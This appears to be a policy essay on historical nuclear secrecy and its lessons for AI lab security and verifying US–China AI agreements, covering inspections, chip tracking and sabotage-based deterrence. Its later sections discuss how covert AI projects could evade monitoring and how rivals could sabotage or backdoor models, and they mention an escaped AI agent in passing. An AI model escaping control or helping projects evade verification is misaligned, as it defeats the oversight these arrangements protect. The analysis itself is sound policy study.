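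Secrecy also damaged relations with Britain, an ally that had helped start the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that their countries would work on the bomb together. The 1946 Act ended most of this cooperation, and most members of Congress who voted for it didn't know about the agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, its sponsor, reportedly told Churchill later that he wouldn't have proposed such restrictions if he had known. Britain spent time and money repeating much of the work and tested its own bomb in 1952, so the cut-off didn't limit the number of nuclear powers. Full cooperation resumed in 1958. One motive for the restrictions was reasonable, since Fuchs had come with the British, but he had already passed on the most valuable wartime secrets by 1946.

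Officials also became worse at predicting what the Soviet Union could do. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information generally expected the Soviet bomb to come later and were less accurate. Over three months in 1945, Groves estimated that it would take seven to ten years, then five to 20, then 15 to 20. In 1946, Bethe and another physicist, Frederick Seitz, published an estimate of five years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in three. In September 1948, less than a year before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

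Gordin blames secrecy for part of this failure. Few forecasters knew about Groves's uranium monopoly, and agencies that held different pieces of evidence couldn't combine them. People also meant different things by "having the bomb", from understanding the design to building a stockpile, and seldom said which. However, the lower estimates were right partly by luck. Groves had correctly identified the industrial obstacles but hadn't expected Stalin to overcome them with forced labour and seized factories. Gordin sees a similar difficulty in AI forecasting, where companies rather than governments hold the private information.

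### What the public wasn't told

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retained it, apparently without explaining this to most of them. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not mention any foreign power in the order. The public got no full account of the experiments until a presidential committee published one in 1995.

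The AEC was also slow to explain fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The AEC took almost a year to publish a detailed account, which showed that such a bomb could contaminate about 7,000 square miles. Some facts about the fallout could have helped foreign scientists work out the bomb's design, so this secrecy was easier to justify than Haywood's order. But people living downwind and officials planning civil defence needed to know how far the danger reached.

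Enforcing the law caused further problems. The rules on secret information limited what prosecutors could present at the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were tried for atomic espionage and later executed. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues describe how the prosecutors relied instead on the fears of the jury and the public.

The most famous test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the activist Howard Morland, had little training in physics and no access to classified documents. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) explains that Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon. Morland wanted to show how weak the secrecy was and had no intention of building anything.

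A federal judge blocked publication in March. To win, the government had to argue that Morland's article was accurate enough to be dangerous, which confirmed that he was on the right track. In September a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the government can make a citizen's own conclusions secret.

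In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reviewed secrecy across the government. It concluded that excessive secrecy left policymakers badly informed and prevented the public from holding them to account. It also argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it classified less. The commission wanted most classified documents to be declassified after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them secret, but Congress did not pass the commission's proposed law.

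Moynihan was especially struck by the decrypted cables that had exposed Fuchs. The Soviet Union had learned from its own spies by 1949 that the Americans were reading the cables, yet the United States kept them secret until 1995. For over 40 years, the secrecy mainly kept the cables from Americans who were arguing about who had been a spy. Classification is also expensive, and Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, puts current American spending on it at roughly $20 billion a year.

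Some critics of secrecy think it works well only in short emergencies. They argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded because its scientists had learned their habits of criticism in open universities, and that a permanently secret organisation would gradually lose those habits. Most of the abuses above came after the war, which gives this view some support. But the National Security Agency has broken codes in secret for decades without any obvious collapse in quality. By the 1970s it knew an important method of attacking ciphers that academics published only around 1990.

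### What happened to 11,000 secret inventions

The best measurements of how secrecy affects research come from another part of the wartime system, patent secrecy orders. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if disclosure might harm national defence. Inventors could not appeal, and they eventually risked two years in prison if they disobeyed. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the orders on a single day in November 1945.

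*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this sudden end to estimate how secrecy had affected later invention. Gross measured this by counting citations, which are references in newer patents to closely related earlier ones. Comparing secret and ordinary patents directly would be misleading, because officials had picked the most important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents received more citations than similar ordinary ones.

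Gross instead compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention from 1940 could stay hidden for about five years, while one from early 1945 stayed hidden for less than a year. He measured the gap in citations between secret patents and ordinary patents from the same year and technical field, and checked how it changed as secrecy got shorter. He used archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979.

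Gross estimates that, among inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940 and received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have delayed or prevented a generation of follow-up work, but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently. Patents that officials considered making secret but left open showed no such effect.

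Gross found no detectable effect for firms with government research contracts. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, which may have let useful work continue. If so, an AI lab could limit the harm from secrecy by sharing its methods with vetted outside researchers. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, so sharing may not fully explain the result.

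Secrecy orders also made firms with a high share of secret applications more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms without government contracts accounted for most of the effect. Patent records can't show whether these firms invented less or only stopped applying for patents.

The orders did keep information out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Terms from secret patents, such as "radar", were no more common in books and later patent texts than terms from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn about the inventions, but it doesn't show whether spies did. Gross also excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

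His results apply only partly to AI labs. The wartime orders often stopped inventors from selling their inventions, whereas a lab that hides a training method can still sell access to the model. The loss of follow-up work is more relevant, because in both cases outside researchers can't build on a method they don't know about.

### Niels Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied project in 1943 and soon began worrying about what would happen after the war. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had good physicists and could build a bomb whatever the Americans did. If it discovered that its allies had developed one in secret, it would assume the worst and race to catch up. He thought telling Stalin about the project before anyone used the bomb would give away little and might make an agreement possible. The agreement would need much greater openness between countries,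 because otherwise each would suspect the others of cheating.

Bohr and Vannevar Bush, the director of America's wartime research, wanted to disclose the history of the bomb's development but not the details of how to manufacture it.

Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Neither wanted to give up an advantage during a war for an agreement that Stalin might reject or break. In July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, which Stalin already knew from his spies. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, partly over inspection. Bohr made his case in an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, about two weeks before the Korean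 War began.

Holloway doubts that Bohr's approach would have prevented the arms race. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed, because their monopoly alarmed him. Rindzevičiūtė adds that Soviet bomb designers were loyal to the regime and deeply suspicious of the West. When the physicist Peter Kapitsa urged international cooperation on atomic energy, he lost his place in the Soviet project.

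Nobody tested Bohr's idea, though. Stalin learned about the bomb from spies, so he also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. He would have drawn a different conclusion from an honest disclosure. That approach might have worked better with a less suspicious leader, but the evidence about Stalin himself is discouraging.

### How far does the comparison with AI labs hold?

Someone who stole the plans for an atomic bomb still had to build it. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Gordin has noted that even where Soviet engineers had full American details, they had to test their own solder, washers and glues because theirs had different properties. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing. They can also check that it works by running it, whereas Beria had doubts about what his spies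 brought him.

AI chips partly play the role that uranium did, because they limit what a thief can do. But Groves held nearly all the known uranium, whereas many companies and countries already own large numbers of AI chips. Fuchs shortened the American lead by perhaps a third at most, while a well-equipped rival that stole a lab's best weights could eliminate the lab's lead in current models almost immediately. The harm from stolen weights is therefore probably greater than nuclear history suggests. That history is a better guide to the theft of training methods, which a thief must still combine with computing power and skill.

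Training methods lose their value much faster than bomb designs do. The physics of fission doesn't change, and a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. Permanent secrecy would therefore make little sense for most AI methods. An automatic expiry date, like the one Moynihan's commission wanted, would suit them better, but the period would have to be much shorter than ten years. Techniques that help people design pathogens are an exception, since they could stay dangerous for as long as bomb designs have.

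Ownership also matters, because frontier labs are companies, whereas the American government owned the fissile material and controlled the weapons laboratories. A company has more reason to hide embarrassing facts from customers and investors, and it may keep worse records. The law requires American agencies to preserve their secret papers, and this helped investigators reconstruct the plutonium injections half a century later. A lab could delete the records of a dangerous experiment unless a law or an outside evaluator required it to keep them.

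On the other hand, a company has much less power over outsiders. It can discipline employees who leak a training method, but it can't declare something secret after a stranger has worked it out from published papers, as the government tried to do with Morland. Independent researchers would lose that protection if the government applied a born-secret rule to AI.

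## Does lab secrecy help or hinder the verification of international AI agreements?

Niels Bohr expected any agreement on the bomb to fail if each country suspected the others of cheating. An agreement to limit AI would face the same problem, since neither the United States nor China would hold back for long without evidence that the other was doing the same. Guarding model weights would probably make that evidence easier to provide, because a state that doesn't fear theft can let inspectors in. Hiding how many chips a lab has, what it is training and what its models can do would make the evidence harder to provide.

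### Why states refuse inspections

Countries spend enormous sums on weapons even though agreements to limit them could leave both sides better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. States refuse because inspectors would see too much. For example, a visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

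A deal needs monitoring that would detect cheating without exposing what the inspected state must hide. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these two requirements the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. In each period the first state can try to arm secretly, at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The state has no reason to cheat if

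δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict or arms race. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because both sides value the future a little less than the present. This condition sets a minimum for τ, which is the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits what the monitor may learn:

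1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ T

W(τ) is what the monitor could get from a conflict by using its inspectors' discoveries. R is what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. T is the total value of lasting peace, with each period contributing 1. If the left side is larger than T, no division of the benefits of peace would keep both states in the deal.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states combined, and a conflict today would give the monitor 50 and the other state 30, destroying the remaining 20. New weapons would raise the other state's payoff from conflict to 70. Suppose also that an attempt to arm costs 1 and succeeds 20% of the time, and that the discount factor δ is 0.99. To deter arming, the monitor must detect at least 19% of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only 10%, it needs inspectors.

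Now suppose inspectors raise the chance of detecting cheating to 50%. If what they learn shifts 5 units of a conflict's value from the inspected state to the monitor, both requirements hold and a deal is possible. If it shifts 15 units, the monitor could get 65 from a conflict, but the security requirement allows at most 63. The deal then fails, even though the inspectors would detect cheating often enough.

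Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a severe trade-off. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

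The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the trade-off between secrecy and verification. They limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily watch, so no inspections were necessary. The same countries failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so only intrusive inspections would have provided convincing evidence of compliance. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

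Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off is decisive. Domestic politics and mistrust also contributed to many failed negotiations. But the cases do show that refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, which matters for any AI lab with something valuable to protect.

### Could inspectors recognise a banned AI project?

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's civilian and military uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will come across more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

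Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed, because the same model can write software for a bank and for an army, and both may depend on it. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which are visible by satellite, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it was built. States could also keep the chips used for frontier training separate from those that run military systems, so that inspecting the training chips would reveal little about the military systems.

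Katzke and Futerman also think an agreement could work with far from perfect verification, because an uncontrolled race would be so dangerous for both sides. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

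These payoffs apply if leaders see superintelligence as a threat to themselves, whoever builds it. A leader who expected to control it and dominate everyone else might prefer racing while the rival holds back to having both sides hold back. Trusting the rival to hold back would then not persuade that leader to do the same, so a treaty would depend on detecting and punishing cheaters.

A banned project may also be harder to recognise than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over several sites, could make it less visible. Reinforcement learning makes recognition harder too, because much of the work is generating answers with a model, which is also how a lab serves its customers. An inspector might therefore see a huge data centre and not know whether it was being used for training or for serving customers.

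### How nuclear inspectors check without seeing everything

States have dealt with this problem longest in nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states verified treaties against acquiring nuclear weapons, American and Soviet or Russian limits on existing weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. Several of these methods have plausible equivalents for AI.

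| Method | Nuclear version | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Declared counts | States report how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors check the figures | A register of advanced AI chips and their locations |
| On-site visits | Inspectors measure material and compare buildings with their declared layouts | Inspectors count chips and look for tampering |
| Yes-or-no devices | A sensor shows whether a missile is a banned type | A device confirms that a training run stayed below a limit |
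| Searches for hidden sites | Spies and satellites produce leads, and inspectors follow them up | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and reports from employees |

The yes-or-no devices are the most relevant to a lab with secrets. In the early 1980s, American negotiators wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides solved the problem with a narrower plan, in which inspectors would continuously monitor one missile factory. They would use a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the factory but wouldn't reveal technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.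 The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system of each kind. Each had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and had detected all of them. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that went undetected. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors once focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

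Strong verification systems also grew out of weak ones. Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of the more important long-range ones. Baker concludes that governments could prepare for an AI treaty by starting with an incomplete system and developing inspection methods that protect the privacy of chip users. He thinks that with such preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. His conclusion applies only to AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips.

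### What carries over to chips and training runs

Chips are easier to count than lines of code because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But chips have many uses, so inspectors also need to know what each one was used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs and later use them to explain the snapshots.

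Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling would not reveal chips that the country never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent approaches so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the hardware, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. Some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

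Verification approaches that depend on employees work poorly when a lab strictly compartmentalises its work, because an employee may not realise that hers belongs to a banned project. A treaty would also have to give employees a protected way to contact inspectors, as a domestic audit would.

The monitoring devices are themselves a security risk, because a lab that can't trust its own suppliers would have to place a rival state's equipment next to its most valuable models. Nuclear specialists have studied a partial solution for warhead inspections. Both sides agree on a simple design and build several identical devices, then one side randomly chooses some to take apart and others to use. Anyone who hides a function in a device therefore risks being caught. But an AI data centre is much more complicated than a radiation detector, and a skilled intelligence service might still find a way to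 hide something.

A lab that builds an SL5 site without planning for monitoring equipment could find it very hard to add later, because every new cable would be another possible route out for the weights. Labs could leave room for this equipment now, before any treaty exists, with little loss of security.

Better training methods would make verification harder. If they keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,600 in four years. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, its electricity demand would fall from 140 megawatts to about two, which is much easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would therefore restrict large training runs and some research, including research that would make the agreement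 harder to verify. Keeping existing methods secret could also slow their spread to hidden projects. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, however, would allow methods to be published widely so that more outsiders can judge the risks.

### How preventing theft helps inspectors

A state could evade a treaty limiting large training runs by stealing a trained model. Verification could miss this because the state would skip training, the most visible part of building a model.

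Theft also makes secret projects more likely to succeed, so monitoring has to be better. In the earlier example, where 20% of attempts succeeded, the monitor needed to detect 19% of the failed ones. If stolen weights raised the success rate to 30%, the monitor would need to detect 36%. Some agreements that spies and satellites could have verified would then require inspectors.

A treaty that allowed several labs to keep dangerous models would need all of them, in every country, to be well protected, because a covert project could steal from the least secure one. The treaty could also require each state to report thefts to the others, since a stolen model might explain suspicious activity elsewhere.

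Security can also make inspections safer for the inspected state. Suppose a lab keeps its weights in a small enclave with a strict limit on outgoing data. Foreign inspectors could count the chips outside and check the seals on the equipment with no realistic chance of taking the weights. If the weights were on an ordinary network, every visitor with a laptop would be a security risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the enclave keeps W(τ) from rising quickly as the inspectors see more.

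The enclave protects methods less well, but an agreement could limit inspectors to equipment and records that reveal the size of a training run, and bar them from researchers' offices and code. The inspected state would still worry about disclosing the locations of its data centres, but satellites already show where the large ones are, and Baker points out that the superpowers agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

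An alternative is a neutral inspector who sees everything but reports only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspector's honesty and security, but the CIA's penetration of the UN teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail. An international AI inspectorate would need excellent information security, since it might hold rival countries' chip records and test results.

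### When security blinds the other side

States have long used spying to check agreements. Spies and newspapers were enough to monitor battleships. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. Coe and Vaynman argue that a similar agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved so much. International nuclear inspectors also rely on tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

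A country can count a rival's data centres from satellite images, but the images don't show what the chips inside are doing. A spy who could read a lab's messages might learn that it had started a training run that an agreement banned. Security strong enough to stop that spy would hide any cheating as well as it protected the lab's other secrets.

Suppose a treaty requires detecting 19% of failed attempts to cheat, and satellites and spies together would detect 25%. The treaty then needs no inspectors. But if stronger lab security shuts out the spies and detection falls to 10%, the treaty can't work without inspectors, and the two states may not be able to agree on them. Securing labs before negotiating a replacement for spying could therefore rule out the simplest kind of agreement.

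Even so, leaving labs vulnerable would be a poor way to support a treaty. A spy with enough access to see what a lab is training may also have enough to steal its methods or weights, and other intelligence services can exploit the same weaknesses. Neither state would be likely to admit that it relied on spying inside the other's labs, so it would be hard to build an agreement on this kind of monitoring.

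A state that can no longer see inside a rival's labs may also assume the worst, as the US Air Force did when it greatly overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide the existence of a superintelligence project, because the construction, electricity use and movement of researchers would reveal it. Other states would probably know that a large project was under way, but not how close it was to success.

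Published test results and computing budgets could reduce these fears, but a government planning to cheat would publish false figures. A suspicious rival would therefore give the figures little weight unless it could check them. An outside evaluator that both governments trusted would help.

Coe and Vaynman expect states with a free press and more public information to be easier to monitor without inspections, and so more likely to reach agreements with each other. American labs gave up some of that advantage when they stopped publishing basic facts about their models, such as how much computing power they used for training. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which shows what those models can do but reveals little about any secret ones.

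### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on their ability to see and sabotage each other's AI projects instead of on a treaty. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to cyberattacks on data centres, and finally to missile strikes. The expectation of this response would deter states from making the attempt.

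Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep a crisis from escalating, they suggest that states make clear what they would respond to and how, and build data centres away from cities. They also want model weights better protected from terrorists and other rogue actors.

The scheme works only if a rival can both detect the project in time and then disable it. Suppose the state running the project values success at 100 and being stopped at −50. It will be deterred only if the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. If the rival has a 90% chance of detecting the project in time and a 90% chance of then disabling it, the chance that it does both is 81%, and the state is deterred. If stronger security cuts the chance of detection to 60%, the combined chance falls to 54%, and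 the project becomes worth the risk.

Security at SL3 would hardly change these numbers, since it isn't meant to stop a leading state. SL5 could change them a great deal, because it would hide the project's progress and block covert tampering, though it would not protect a data centre from missiles. If a rival could no longer sabotage a training run quietly, it would have to choose between attacking openly and letting the project continue. Stronger security might therefore make a crisis more violent without making the project safe.

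The period before labs finish hardening their security could be especially dangerous, because China would have a reason to act sooner if it expected American labs to be beyond its reach within a year. Katzke and Futerman describe a wider dilemma for any country racing towards superintelligence. Rivals can copy the project and keep pace if their spies can get in, but may attack it if they can't. Concentrating the work at a few very secure sites would also make a single attack more damaging.

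Critics doubt that the deterrence would work even without hardening. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may misjudge each other's progress, because chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress and an important advance in methods could go unnoticed. A state might then act too late, or attack a project that was nowhere near dangerous. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, objects that the scheme lacks a clear line that states could recognise early enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question whether sabotage could reliably stop a project that its owner had spread out and protected. If a data centre were destroyed, copies of the weights in another building would survive.

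If these critics are right, there is little deterrence for SL5 to undermine. The objection to hardening is strongest if covert sabotage currently works well and nothing else will restrain the leading powers. Even then, leaving a lab open to sabotage carries a serious risk, because a rival that can sabotage the lab to prevent dominance could also plant a backdoor or disable the controls on a dangerous model.

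Inspections could warn rivals early enough for deterrence to work without giving them access to weights and training data. A state that found a banned project could then threaten sanctions or faster development of its own before considering force. But such inspections require an agreement, and the United States and China have only begun to discuss the risks of AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

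In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the warning channel was working yet.

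The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start.

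The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, and both armies would refuse to open their command systems. In Vaynman and Volpe's analysis, limits are hardest when permitted and forbidden uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces, and both conditions apply here. The promise may still be useful as a shared norm.

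The warning channel would require much less disclosure. Each country would choose what to report, so it could describe an escaped AI agent or a stolen model without revealing any weights or methods. The channel would not prove that either country was complying with an agreement, but it could become the sort of limited first step that Baker recommends. It would depend on labs promptly reporting serious incidents to their own governments, which the laws described earlier only partly require.

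Competition over chips continues alongside these talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users could rent. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as one of several tests of the two countries' improved relations. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

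Separate chip industries would complicate a future agreement. If the United States and China bought from the same few manufacturers, inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they found. Chips that China designed and made itself would be harder to track, and China would have little reason to trust monitoring features built into American chips. The two governments would need to agree on hardware that both could inspect, which could take years.

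Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's data centres.
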